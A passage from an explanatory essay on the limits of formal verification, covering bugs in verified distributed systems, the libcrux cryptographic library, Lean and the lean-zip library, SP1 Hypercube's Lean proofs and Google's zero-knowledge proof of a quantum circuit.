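Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified distributed systems (LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra) to see what kinds of mistakes verification might prevent. Of 555 confirmed bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The verified systems had no protocol bugs, and this comparison makes it more likely that the proofs are the reason. A mistake in verified code survives only if the specification or the verifier has a matching mistake, whereas a single mistake in a shim is enough to cause a failure.

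However, protocol bugs made up only about 2% of the sample. Storage on individual machines accounted for 230 bugs and management tools for 160, and the verified systems did not yet have many such features. The researchers warn against comparing the two groups' bug counts, because the unverified systems were far larger and had many users to report problems.

They also acknowledge that three research prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample, and that they can't know how many bugs they missed. MIT's lecture notes on the paper, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, likewise say that the verified code may contain undiscovered bugs. The notes mention similar problems in FSCQ, a verified file system. Its specification for one operation did not match what some users expected, and the unverified Haskell code connecting it to the operating system had bugs.

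The study's evidence about the rest of the trusted computing base is weaker. Fonseca and colleagues emphasise that the bugs were in the interface code and not in components such as the operating system, but they had decided not to look for bugs in those components. They spent months searching the protocols for bugs, so the contrast between the interface code and the verified protocols is much more convincing. The three systems total about 108,000 lines, while the specifications, shims and auxiliary tools where the bugs clustered typically amount to a few hundred.

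## libcrux: a verified cryptographic library with errors in its specifications

The three systems Fonseca and colleagues studied were research prototypes, but libcrux is in everyday use. It is a library of cryptographic functions written in Rust, and its users include the messaging app Signal and projects at Google. The company Cryspen took part of the code from HACL*, an older verified library, and wrote the rest itself. The tool hax translates the Rust code into F*, a language for writing proofs, and an automatic prover completes much of the proof. Cryspen also developed hpke-rs, which implements a standard way of encrypting data to a recipient's public key.

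Cryspen launched a cryptographic engineering spin-off with *Announcing CE Labs* (2026), and later versions of the criticism use the name CE Labs. Cryspen has since renamed itself pereq.

The package's one-line description is "The Formally Verified Cryptography Library", but Cryspen warns in the introduction to *libcrux* that the library is in pre-release and asks anyone who wants to use it in a product to get in touch first. One component implements ML-KEM, a standard that lets two parties agree on a secret key and is designed to resist quantum computers. According to the component's description, reproduced in Rust Digger's *libcrux-ml-kem* (2024), the verified code includes the arithmetic, the conversion of numbers to and from bytes, and the generic code for the high-level algorithms. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) quotes Cryspen as offering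 "the highest level of assurance".

### Thirteen vulnerabilities

Kobeissi, who works at the security firm Symbolic Software, first released *Verification Theatre* in February 2026 and last revised it in June. The title refers to the gap between what developers claim to have verified and what they have actually verified. The paper describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, eleven of them new. Nine were in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs.

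Most of the nine were simple mistakes. For each message it encrypts, hpke-rs needs a nonce, a number that must never repeat under the same key. The library derived the nonce from a 32-bit counter, which silently went back to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. The nonces then repeated, which can expose messages. Another mistake was in the code that verifies signatures made with ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. The code has to reject a signature if certain numbers in it are too large, but it used a limit so high that the check could never fail, like the faulty assertion in Chapar's photo example.

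### Bytes in the wrong order

One of the nine mistakes stopped some Signal users from reading their messages. Signal keeps changing the keys that protect a conversation, a technique called a ratchet. According to Signal, the two devices keep agreeing on new shared secrets through a key-encapsulation mechanism, such as ML-KEM, to withstand quantum computers.

A computer can store a multi-byte number with either its largest or smallest part first. libcrux has separate versions of ML-KEM for different processors, and they didn't handle this order consistently. Devices that read the same bytes in different orders get different numbers, so they can end up with different keys. Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, a summary of Kobeissi's paper, places the error in an interface for performing the key exchange in stages. It reports decryption failures on several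 operating systems before the error was fixed.

No proof caught this because the code was outside the verification boundary. Verifying each version separately might not have been enough, since two versions can each be internally consistent and still disagree. The proofs would have had to use a single specification that fixed the byte order. Bhargavan writes that HACL* users also commonly found bugs in unverified C code, such as the code that handles byte order on particular platforms.

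### A rounding constant from the wrong formula

ML-KEM calculates with whole numbers from 0 to 3,328. To shorten messages, the sender compresses each number to *d* bits. The recipient decompresses the result, *y*, by working out 3329*y*/2ᵈ and rounding to the nearest whole number. A program can round a division by *N* by adding *N*/2 first and then discarding the remainder. Decompression divides by 2ᵈ, so the correct formula is

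⌊(3329*y* + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋.

Cryspen's specification added 1,664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. Somebody probably copied the constant from compression, where it is correct because compression divides by 3,329. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* gives the example of *d* = 1, where the standard turns 0 into 0 and 1 into 1,665, but the specification turned them into 832 and 2,496.

Symbolic Software also writes that the specification and the standard disagree on every input for all five values of *d* that ML-KEM uses. This is true for four of them, but when *d* is 11, the two formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, including zero, so a reviewer who tried only a few inputs for that *d* could have missed the error.

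The Rust code used the correct formula. If F* had checked the code against the specification, the proof would have failed and exposed the mistake. But the build settings listed the relevant module as "admitted", so F* accepted its proofs without checking them. The project's status table still recorded the module as fully verified. In IronFleet, by contrast, the verifier did check the code against the specification, but the specification required too little.

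Testing the specification would have exposed the error too. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verified 16,700 lines of Rust, much of it for SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. Their specifications can run as programs, so the team ran them on official test inputs and compared the results with the published answers. They also proved that the specifications have expected properties, such as that decryption reverses encryption.

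### A multiplication that ignored one of its numbers

For speed, libcrux uses AVX2, a set of processor instructions that work on several numbers at once. F* can't verify what a processor does, so the developers have to describe each instruction's behavior, and the proofs assume those descriptions are correct. Some of the descriptions for ML-DSA relied on a function that was supposed to multiply two numbers, *x* and *y*. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) explains that the function multiplied *x* by itself instead.

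The prover didn't detect the error because the developers had marked the definition as hidden. F* instead used about five statements about the function as assumptions, for example that multiplying by zero gives zero. These statements describe correct multiplication, so they contradict the definition, which makes 3 times 0 equal 9. Any attempt to prove them from the definition in F* would have failed.

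The running program was not affected, since it uses the processor's multiplication. Symbolic Software's conclusion that any proof built on these assumptions is unsound probably overstates the damage. A prover can derive anything from a contradiction, but only if it uses both of the conflicting statements. Here the prover was given only the assumptions, which Symbolic Software itself says describe multiplication correctly, and the post identifies no faulty code that a proof had approved. The error was still dangerous, because a later proof could have used the definition as well.

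Ho and colleagues also have to describe processor instructions by hand. They copy the descriptions from the manufacturers' reference documents and list them among the things a reader must trust.

### Two more errors in the ML-KEM files

The specification of ML-KEM encryption left out a step that the Rust code included. ML-KEM converts its data into another form for fast multiplication, and the missing step converts the product back, which has to happen before anything is added to it. No F* proof had shown that the code matched the specification, so the difference went unnoticed.

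The remaining error was in a proof about unpacking 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095. A lemma, a smaller result used in a larger proof, stated that each of these numbers fits into a single bit. No prover could have established that, but the build settings classed the module as slow to verify and skipped its proofs by default.

Symbolic Software found three conflicting descriptions of that module. The status table listed "yes" for correctness, a comment at the top of the file marked it "Lax", meaning that F* had not fully checked it, and the build settings made F* accept its proofs without checking them. A user who read only the table would have wrongly believed that F* had fully checked the module.

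### Five types of failure

Kobeissi sorts the failures into five types. The table follows Red Sky Alliance's descriptions of them and pairs each type with a matching error from the two libraries.

| Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| A processor-specific operation differs from the model in the proof | Replacement code for a missing Arm instruction produced wrong hashes |
| Code that calls verified functions omits a check or mishandles an error | One malformed message could crash a program that used libcrux |
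| A specification is consistent but lacks a rule that real uses need | libcrux did not enforce the single form of signature that Bitcoin requires |
| Code that joins verified parts contains a slip | The ML-DSA verifier compared the wrong count with a limit |
| A specification or proof is wrong | The decompression formula used the wrong constant |

The wrong hashes were known before Kobeissi's work. In November 2025, Filippo Valsorda reported that the same starting value gave different ML-DSA keys on two Arm machines. GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025) attributes this to an "unverified fallback", which also caused wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures.

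The missing rule about signatures is the same kind of failure as IronFleet's missing rule about repeated requests.

### How AWS describes its proofs

Kobeissi compared libcrux with the verified parts of AWS's cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both, but the two projects managed them differently. Red Sky Alliance reports that AWS says its proofs cover only portions of its libraries, runs the proofs automatically whenever the code changes, and keeps machine-readable records of what it has verified on which platforms.

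The AWS-LC library uses an implementation of ML-KEM called mlkem-native. The developers of mlkem-native publish a document on the scope, assumptions and risks of their proofs, and ask readers to report any risk it leaves out. An earlier paper on AWS-LC, *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody*, discloses that its proofs cover only inputs of certain fixed sizes, which the researchers chose to exercise every branch of the code. This is a significant limit, since people usually expect a proof to cover all inputs, but readers of the paper know about it.

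Good documentation helps users judge which mistakes remain possible, but it does not prevent them. ICMC's *Understanding Formal Verification* (2026), the programme entry for a conference talk, describes a case in which the verification approach chosen for mlkem-native missed a problem.

Kobeissi also proposes a review that needs only a text editor and command-line tools. The reviewer finds the code and modules that the build excludes from checking, compares the specification with the published standard, and confirms that the proofs reach the prover. Finally, the reviewer compares the project's public claims with its build settings.

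### Cryspen's reply

Bhargavan replied for Cryspen on 12 February, a week after the first criticism. He wrote that the guarantees extend only to the verified modules, that libcrux is young and only partly verified, and that the repository documents which modules and properties the proofs cover. He added, "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code", but conceded that specifications can be wrong, since the HACL* team had twice found bugs in theirs over nine years. That week, Cryspen had also begun revising its documentation to describe the guarantees more precisely.

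| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 February 2026 | Symbolic Software publishes its first criticism, and Kobeissi submits the paper |
| 12 February | Cryspen replies, and Symbolic Software responds with three errors in the ML-KEM specification and proofs |
| 19 February | Symbolic Software adds the multiplication error |
| 4 March | Cryspen fixes two bugs in the ML-DSA verifier |
| 25 June | Kobeissi posts the last revision, and Cryspen announces CE Labs |

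When Bhargavan wrote that nobody had found bugs in verified code, Symbolic Software had not yet published any of the four errors in specifications and proofs. Whether those errors make the statement false is still disputed. Cryspen can say that the verified code had no known bugs, because the running code was correct in all four cases, but Kobeissi counts specifications and proofs as part of what Cryspen presented as verified. Kobeissi has the better case about the status table, which recorded proofs as complete when F* had not checked them. But because F* had not checked those proofs, the ML-KEM errors are poor evidence that formal verification itself misses bugs.

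The two sides also disagree about whether Cryspen runs all its proofs. Bhargavan writes that every proposed change must "reverify all the code" before the developers accept it. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automated process that enabled the proofs for slow modules. If that search was complete, the automated checks skipped some modules that the documentation listed as verified.

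Bhargavan says Cryspen always explains what it verifies and under which assumptions. The pre-release warning and the list of verified components support this claim, but the one-line description and the status table do not. Someone choosing a library would probably read the short description first and might never look at the build settings.

### Independent evidence

Kobeissi found most of these bugs, leads the criticism, and has a commercial interest in the subject. Symbolic Software sells security audits, and in May 2026 it released hpke-ng, a competitor to hpke-rs. Public advisories confirm several of the bugs but do not always support Kobeissi's account of how serious the bugs were.

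They do support it for the repeated nonces. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) criticizes Cryspen for rating this bug as medium. *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context*, an entry in RustSec's public database of vulnerabilities in Rust software, rates it critical (9.3 out of 10) and lists version 0.6.0 as the first with a fix.

Symbolic Software had warned that the wrong comparison in the ML-DSA verifier might help an attacker forge signatures. RustSec's *Panic in Signature Hint Decoding During Verification* rates the bug 8.7 (high) because it can crash a program, but records no effect on data integrity.

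Symbolic Software also says that Cryspen closed its four proposed fixes, blocked its account, called its disclosures "irresponsible" and then applied the fixes without credit. The complaint about credit is at least partly wrong. Cryspen's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), names Kobeissi as the first to report two of the bugs, and it was last changed on 27 February, before the complaint appeared. Symbolic Software itself notes that Cryspen credited the discoverer in the two fixes of 4 March.

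Anyone can confirm the decompression error by working through the formula. *cross checking post quantum kem part 2* (bshastry, 2026) compared several ML-KEM libraries, including libcrux, in about 181 million checks and found no differences, which is outside evidence that the running ML-KEM code is sound. The account of the byte-order error in Signal comes from Kobeissi's paper.

*Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) examines hax, the tool that translates Rust into F* for verification. Kobeissi deliberately wrote five programs that contain security gaps but pass their tests and translate without warnings. These programs are not bugs in libcrux, but they show that the translator belongs in the trusted computing base.

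In May, OSV's *Signature Verification on AVX2 Platforms Mishandles Edge Case* (2026) reported that libcrux's AVX2 code for ML-DSA could accept an invalid signature if an attacker had also generated the key. Cryspen's build files listed several AVX2 modules for verification, but the advisory does not record whether the faulty code was in one of them. If it was, and F* had checked its proofs, this would be the kind of bug that Bhargavan said nobody had found.

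## lean-zip and SP1 Hypercube: what two Lean verifications left out

Cryspen had to translate libcrux from Rust into F* before proving anything about the code, which meant trusting the translator too. Programs written in Lean don't need that step, because Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. Leonardo de Moura created Lean, and the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) dates its introduction to 2013 and calls it the most widely embraced proof assistant so far.

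A small program called the *kernel*, a few thousand lines long, checks every step of a Lean proof. De Moura argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that users therefore need not trust the person or AI model that wrote the proof. Running a Lean program instead requires a compiler and a *runtime*, which allocates memory and reads files. A theorem about a Lean program concerns its definition in Lean's logic, so applying the theorem to the running program also means trusting the compiler and the runtime.

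### A compression library written and proved by Claude

In February 2026, de Moura announced lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used C compression library zlib. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had given the task to Claude, which had no special training in theorem proving. With little human guidance, Claude wrote the library, ran it through zlib's existing tests and then proved theorems about it.

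The main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing data with lean-zip returns the original, at any compression level, for any data smaller than 2³⁰ bytes (about a gigabyte). De Moura explains the size limit as a by-product of how Claude built the proof. Claude needed a cap on the number of steps and chose a data size for which that cap was enough. A human engineer would probably have removed the limit.

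This guarantee is useful but limited. It does not require the compressed data to be smaller, so two functions that simply returned their input would satisfy it. It also covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, whereas a decompressor in everyday use must handle files from strangers, some damaged or malicious. Claude proved similar theorems for two related formats, and zlib's tests give some evidence that lean-zip behaves like zlib, but neither the theorems nor the tests establish what happens with every malformed file.

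### 106 million runs

In April, Kiran Gopinathan, a programmer who blogs as kirancodes, tested lean-zip with malformed files and described the test in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Gopinathan removed the theorems, the documentation and the optional links to the C library, then gave the remaining code to a Claude agent. Removing the theorems took away a reason for the agent to treat the code as correct and stop early.

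Claude ran 16 fuzzers in parallel, which fed odd inputs to lean-zip's compressor, decompressors and archive readers while other tools checked for memory errors. It also wrote 48 test files modelled on known vulnerabilities in zlib. After about 19 hours and 105,823,818 executions, it had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it had found one in the Lean runtime and a way to crash lean-zip's archive reader.

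The runtime error was in the function that reserves memory for arrays. It added 24 bytes to the requested size for its own records. If the request was close to the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wrapped round to a small number, much as the nonce counter in hpke-rs did. The runtime then reserved a tiny buffer and wrote past its end. Every version of Lean 4 before the fix had this error, and it could affect any Lean program that used these arrays. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026) records the fix on 14 April, along with extra checks that turn similar overflows into crashes.

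The crash came from a missing check. A ZIP archive lists the size of each compressed file inside it, and lean-zip requested that much memory without comparing the figure with the size of the archive. An archive that listed an absurdly large size made the program run out of memory. The ordinary `unzip` program rejects such archives.

Gopinathan describes the code that Claude received as "purely the verified code", but the archive reader had no theorems even in the original. The archive reader's missing check also let a malformed archive reach the overflow, because it passed the false size directly to the runtime. A verified archive reader that rejected impossible sizes would have protected lean-zip from both bugs.

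The absence of memory errors in the application code is better evidence for Lean as a language than for the proofs. Claude, which did not yet know the code had proofs, credited Lean's type system with ruling out whole classes of errors. A Lean program with no theorems would have much of the same protection, and the unverified archive reader had no memory errors of its own either. In addition, the tools checked for memory errors and crashes, while the main theorem is about whether data survives compression intact. Gopinathan reports no separate test of that property.

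### An argument about the title

After bumbledraven (2026) shared the post on Hacker News, the commenter ctmnt objected to its title, writing that Gopinathan had found no errors in the proven code and that the runtime is separate from the kernel, which does the proving. Another commenter compared the title to blaming a test suite for a bug in a file it doesn't test. Gopinathan replied that the entire binary is a fair target, because a user who loses money through a buffer overflow will take little comfort in learning that the runtime was at fault.

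The objection to the title is right. Lean had proved theorems about part of the program, and those theorems remained true despite both bugs. But the promotion of lean-zip had encouraged the same confusion. In his March talk, *Lean* (2026), de Moura summed up the result on a slide as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." The theorem has a size limit, and part of the library had no theorems. The crash would have surprised a user who had seen only the slide, and Gopinathan's post was a fair answer to that user.

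### A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

The overflow did not affect what anyone could prove about lean-zip, but in September the security firm Trail of Bits reported a fault in compiled code that did affect proofs. The firm's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows a few lines of Lean that appear to prove a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove, whereas Anthropic's genuine Lean proof is 13 million lines long.

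Lean normally calculates a value during a proof by applying the definitions step by step, which is reliable but can be slow. An author can instead use `native_decide`, which runs compiled code and adds the answer to the proof as an unproved axiom. This is safe only if the compiled code always agrees with the definitions.

The compiled code for one function, which cuts a piece out of a string, did not match the function's definition. If the starting position was extremely large, the definition gave an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. Trail of Bits could therefore prove that the same string was both empty and not empty, and from that contradiction they could prove anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

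Lean's editor displayed blue check marks beside the result. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, these mean that the kernel has accepted a proof that follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. Here, the kernel had correctly checked an argument containing a false axiom that the compiled code had supplied, so Trail of Bits says the fault was not in the kernel.

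A user could have detected the problem by running the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Lean's logic has three standard axioms, which its developers consider harmless. The list for the false proof contained those three and a fourth with "native" in its name. The extra axiom would have shown that the proof relied on compiled code, but not that the code was wrong.

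Lean's developers had known for some time that this shortcut was risky. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), an archive of discussions among Lean's users and developers, Eric Wieser described `native_decide` as "well-known to have soundness bugs" after somebody reported an earlier bug. Morrison pointed out in another discussion there that Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, forbids it. Henrik Böving defended it as a way to run one's own calculations quickly when no outsider can insert code into them. The developers fixed the memory error behind Trail of Bits' example about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement within five days.

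### Errors in the kernel

The kernel also had errors that summer. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about sequences of whole numbers. Kumar had produced the disproof with AI assistance. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a false statement and reported it on 28 July, and the developers had a fix an hour later.

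This time the kernel had accepted an invalid argument, so the list of axioms would have looked normal. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) notes that nanoda, an independently written kernel, did not have the same bug. However, Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the bug in Lean's kernel and an unrelated bug in nanoda that its developer had only just fixed.

More repairs followed in August. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes a false proof that both kernels accepted. It also describes a runtime memory error that could corrupt the official kernel and let it accept a false statement. A Hacker News commenter had suspected in April that a runtime bug could do this, since nobody can use the kernel without the rest of Lean. The kernel and runtime are therefore less separate than ctmnt's objection implied, although the lean-zip overflow did not lead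 to a false proof.

An honest author is unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident without noticing, as Monniaux and Boulmé argued about Coq. But an operator who supplies a proof about their own guardrail may not be honest. The Lean Language Reference groups unreviewed proofs from AI models with malicious ones, and recommends a tool called `comparator` for both. The user has to state the right theorem themselves, and the tool then checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement, uses only permitted axioms and is accepted by several independent kernels.

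### Sixty-two instructions

Most of the problems with the verification of SP1 Hypercube were unrelated to Lean itself. SP1 Hypercube, a zkVM from the company Succinct, runs programs compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design. It divides the instructions among *chips*, each with its own table and equations. Verifying it means showing that any row that satisfies a chip's equations describes a correct step. If the equations were too loose, a dishonest prover could fill in a wrong result and still get the proof accepted.

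In October 2025, Succinct's *Formal Verification of SP1 Hypercube* announced that Succinct and the security company Nethermind had used Lean to verify the core of the machine against the official formal description of RISC-V. It listed 62 instructions. A later post, *SP1 Hypercube Is Now Live on Mainnet*, claimed "complete formal verification of all core RISC-V constraints".

The Ethereum Foundation, which had helped pay for the work, published a review in May 2026. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, found complete and correct proofs for 51 of the 62.

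| Instructions | Announced | Complete and correct | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | 41 | 40 | SLTI had an empty theorem |
| Jumps, branches and address loading | 10 | 7 | JALR's theorem excluded valid inputs; LUI and AUIPC had no theorem |
| Memory | 11 | 4 | Six loads had unfinished proofs, four of them with the wrong specification; LD had no theorem |

Nethermind's contract covered only the arithmetic and logic instructions, and Nethermind proved all but one of them correctly. Succinct took on the other 21 instructions itself and completed the proofs for 11.

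The theorem for addition is typical of the ones that were right. Suppose a row satisfies all the addition chip's equations, represents a real instruction rather than padding, and has columns that match the machine's state before the instruction. Then the RISC-V description and SP1 produce the same state after it.

### An empty theorem

SLTI records whether a number in a register is smaller than a constant. Its chip handles several kinds of comparison, so the theorem has to assume that one column of the table, which marks the kind of instruction, contains 1. Somebody had copied a line from the proof for a different comparison, which assumes that the same column contains 0. Lean automatically included both assumptions in the theorem.

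No column can contain 0 and 1 at once, so the SLTI theorem's assumptions could never hold and it applied to no rows. That made the theorem *vacuously true*, meaning it would have been true even of a chip that always gave the wrong answer.

Lean's kernel was right to accept the proof. `#print axioms` would not have exposed the contradiction, because it was in the theorem's assumptions and not in an axiom. De Moura argues that trying to prove something exposes wrong assumptions, because the proof then can't be finished. That often happens, but here the wrong assumption made the proof trivial.

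SP1 had implemented SLTI correctly from the start. Gunton writes that the intended theorem was easy to prove once the line was corrected, and that the error had created no opening for an attack. But while the theorem was empty, a programmer could have broken SLTI in a later version without any proof failing.

Alex Hicks found the mistake with the help of an AI agent. The agent listed every theorem with its goal and assumptions, then judged whether each was reasonable given the RISC-V standard. Gunton thinks people who only read the lists of assumptions would have missed the mistake.

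### The same mistake at AWS

Proofs that pass because they check nothing are an old problem. *Verifying Verified Code* (Priya, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) examined 169 small proofs that AWS maintained for aws-c-common, a C library that many other AWS libraries depend on. Each proof covers one function. A tool searches for a run, up to a certain size, that meets the stated assumptions but violates an assertion at the end. The researchers spent a year adapting the proofs to other verification tools, and found several bugs in the specifications but no new ones in the library.

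One mistake was in the proof for a function that swaps two entries in a queue. Somebody had written "and" instead of "or" in a condition, so one of the assertions could never run. In the researchers' simplified version, the program reaches the assertion only if a number *a* is both less than *b* − 5 and at least *b* + 5. The assertion passed because no run could reach it, unlike the one in Chapar's photo check, which passed because it was always true. The mistake had been there for at least two years. AWS's coverage report showed that the assertion never ran, but apparently nobody noticed.

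Another proof concerned a function that multiplies two numbers and reports an error if the result is too large to store. The assertion tested whether adding the numbers would overflow, instead of multiplying them. To save time, the proof allowed only two values for one of the numbers, zero and the largest possible, and the wrong test happens to give the right answer for both. The researchers found the mistake when they removed the restriction. AWS corrected the assertion, but Priya and colleagues argue that the correction may have introduced a new problem. When AWS's tool runs the proof, it replaces the multiplication function with its own, so the proof no longer examines any code that the library runs.

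The researchers found the unreachable assertion with *vacuity detection*, which tests whether at least one run can reach each assertion. The method produced false alarms, partly because compilers delete unreachable code before the tool can check it. The team also did not know how many errors remained. Still, the method indirectly helped the researchers find an error in how the proofs described memory allocation. After they reported it, AWS reviewed all its proofs of this kind and fixed many other errors.

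A similar test would have caught the SLTI error, since nobody could have produced a row that met the theorem's assumptions. It would be just as useful for a verified guardrail, because a theorem that the guardrail blocks every dangerous reply is worthless if its assumptions rule out every reply. An execution proof for that guardrail would look the same whether or not the theorem had this flaw.

### Wrong, unfinished and missing theorems

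A load instruction copies data from memory into a register. LH and LHU copy two bytes, and LW and LWU copy four. Succinct's specifications set the width to one byte for all four instructions, so the theorems compared SP1 with an instruction it was not supposed to carry out.

The proofs of those theorems were also unfinished, as were the proofs for LB and LBU, which do load a single byte. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that lets an author leave a gap in a proof. All six proofs depended on lemmas with such gaps. These lemmas described how to fill the rest of the register when the loaded number is shorter. Gunton points out that filling the gaps would not have verified the right behaviour for the four instructions with the wrong width. Trying to fill them might have revealed the mistake, though, because a chip that loads four bytes shouldn't match a description of loading one. The decompression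 formula in libcrux went uncorrected for much the same reason, as nobody had made the prover compare it with the code.

`#print axioms` shows whether a theorem depends on `sorry`, so Succinct could have found these six gaps by running it once on each theorem. It could not have found the gaps for LUI, AUIPC and LD this way, because those instructions had no theorems. Succinct had brought SP1's equations for them into Lean but had not stated what the equations were supposed to achieve. To find those three gaps, someone had to compare the list of announced instructions with the list of theorems.

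SP1 passes the official RISC-V tests for nearly all its instructions, which is good evidence that it computes the right answers when the prover is honest. But Gunton ran the tests on the part of SP1 that executes programs, so they can't show that the equations would reject a wrong answer from a dishonest prover, which the missing proofs should have established.

### A jump that SP1 could not prove

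The tests did reveal a fault in SP1's handling of JALR, a RISC-V instruction that adds a constant to the value in a register, sets the last bit of the sum to zero and jumps to the resulting address. SP1 didn't set the last bit to zero and required the sum itself to be a multiple of 4. If the sum is 1,001, a RISC-V processor jumps to 1,000, but SP1's prover crashed.

The theorem for JALR assumed that the sum was a multiple of 4, so it excluded the inputs on which SP1 was wrong. According to a comment beside the assumption, it could be proved from the equations in a newer version of SP1.

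This fault blocked valid proofs but did not admit false ones, so in zero-knowledge terms SP1 was incomplete but not unsound. Even if the prover had not crashed, the equations would have made the verifier reject the proof. Gunton says the verification aimed only at soundness, so the fault lay outside its scope, but the announcement had used the broader word "correctness". An operator who ran a guardrail on SP1 might have been unable to prove an honest run, and an attacker might have used the fault to disrupt a proving service.

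The practical risk was small because compilers almost never produce such jumps. Succinct acknowledged the fault promptly and fixed it in SP1 6.1.0. Gunton had not tried to update the Lean proofs to match.

### Beyond single instructions

Even a correct theorem for every instruction would not have covered the whole of SP1, because each theorem is about one row of one table. Concluding that a program ran correctly from start to finish also requires trusting the mechanism that links the tables and the one that keeps memory consistent between steps. Succinct's announcement listed both as assumptions, and Gunton gives it credit for that. The proofs also include an axiom that SP1's optional memory protection is switched off, so the theorems don't apply to a program that runs with it on.

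One flaw outside the 62 instructions could have been more serious than any of the gaps within them. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-32612* describes a missing consistency check in the part of SP1 that verifies one proof inside another. Without the check, a prover could give conflicting descriptions of the tables and potentially misrepresent the equations. Succinct also fixed this flaw in version 6.1.0.

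The repository also specifies the version of Lean but not the version of SP1 from which Succinct extracted the equations, so a user who receives a proof from SP1 can't tell whether the theorems apply to the software that produced it. Gunton recommends that developers record these versions, repeat the extraction and rebuild the proofs whenever the relevant code changes, and have both a person and an AI model review the theorems before any announcement. Gunton also suggests stating a few theorems about the system as a whole, because readers struggle to work out what dozens of small ones prove together. A newer project, Reservoir's *SP1 Lean*, aims to connect the equations that SP1's chips actually enforce with the official RISC-V description.

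Such a project can establish that SP1 follows a program's instructions, but not that the program itself is correct. A faulty program run on SP1 can still produce a valid proof, as happened with a claim from Google about a quantum circuit.

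## Google's quantum circuit claim: a valid proof from a faulty program

Most cryptocurrencies use elliptic curves for their digital signatures. A user signs with a private key and publishes a matching public key. An ordinary computer can't work out the private key from the public key in any reasonable time, but a large enough quantum computer could, using Shor's algorithm. Nobody has built one yet, so people planning new defences want to know how large it would have to be.

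*Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) announced on 31 March that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (quantum bits) would be enough, about a twentieth of the earlier estimate. Google's quantum group had found a more efficient circuit, or sequence of operations for the machine. The group kept the circuit secret to avoid helping attackers, but an alarming estimate without evidence could itself damage confidence in cryptocurrencies, so Google published a zero-knowledge proof. The quantum computing researcher Scott Aaronson wrote in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* that this was the first new mathematical result he had seen announced that way.

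### What Google proved

The proof covers the step of the attack that takes the most computation, adding two points on secp256k1, the curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) gives limits for two secret circuits, one designed to use fewer qubits and the other to use fewer Toffoli gates. Toffoli gates, which flip one qubit if two others are both 1, largely determine how long the attack takes.

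The checking program is public and written in Rust. It takes a secret circuit as input and does four things:

1. It publishes a hash of the circuit.
2. It uses the circuit's own bytes to generate 9,024 test inputs.
3. It simulates the circuit on each input and stops with an error if an answer is wrong.
4. It checks that the circuit's costs are within the stated limits.

Google ran this program on SP1, the zkVM that Succinct had partly verified in Lean. The proof therefore showed that some secret circuit had passed the program's tests within the published limits. A commenter on Aaronson's blog objected that people learn nothing from the hash of an unseen circuit. Craig Gidney, one of the Google researchers, replied that the proof shows the hash belongs to a circuit that passed the tests.

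The circuit doesn't have to be right every time, because Shor's algorithm tolerates a few errors. If a circuit gave wrong answers on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing 9,024 random tests would be at most

0.99⁹⁰²⁴ ≈ 2⁻¹³¹.

Google couldn't design the circuit around known test inputs, because any change to the circuit also changes the inputs.

The total number of Toffoli gates for the whole attack comes from a calculation outside the proof. The attack needs 28 point additions, each with about 197,000 extra Toffoli gates for table lookups. For the circuit that saves qubits, the total is (2,700,000 + 197,000) × 28, or about 81 million, which is within the 90 million Google announced.

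Babbush and colleagues point out that the proof's final stage relies on elliptic curves, so a quantum computer large enough to carry out the attack could also forge the proof.

### A forged proof with better figures

Two weeks after Google's announcement, Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits produced a proof with better figures than either of Google's. The table lists the limits given in Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*.

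| Limit | Google, fewest qubits | Google, fewest gates | Trail of Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 17,000,000 | 17,000,000 | 8,300,000 |
| Qubits | 1,175 | 1,425 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates | 2,700,000 | 2,100,000 | 0 |

Google's original verifier accepted this proof under the same verification key as Google's own proof. The key identifies the program that ran, much as a measurement does in an attestation.

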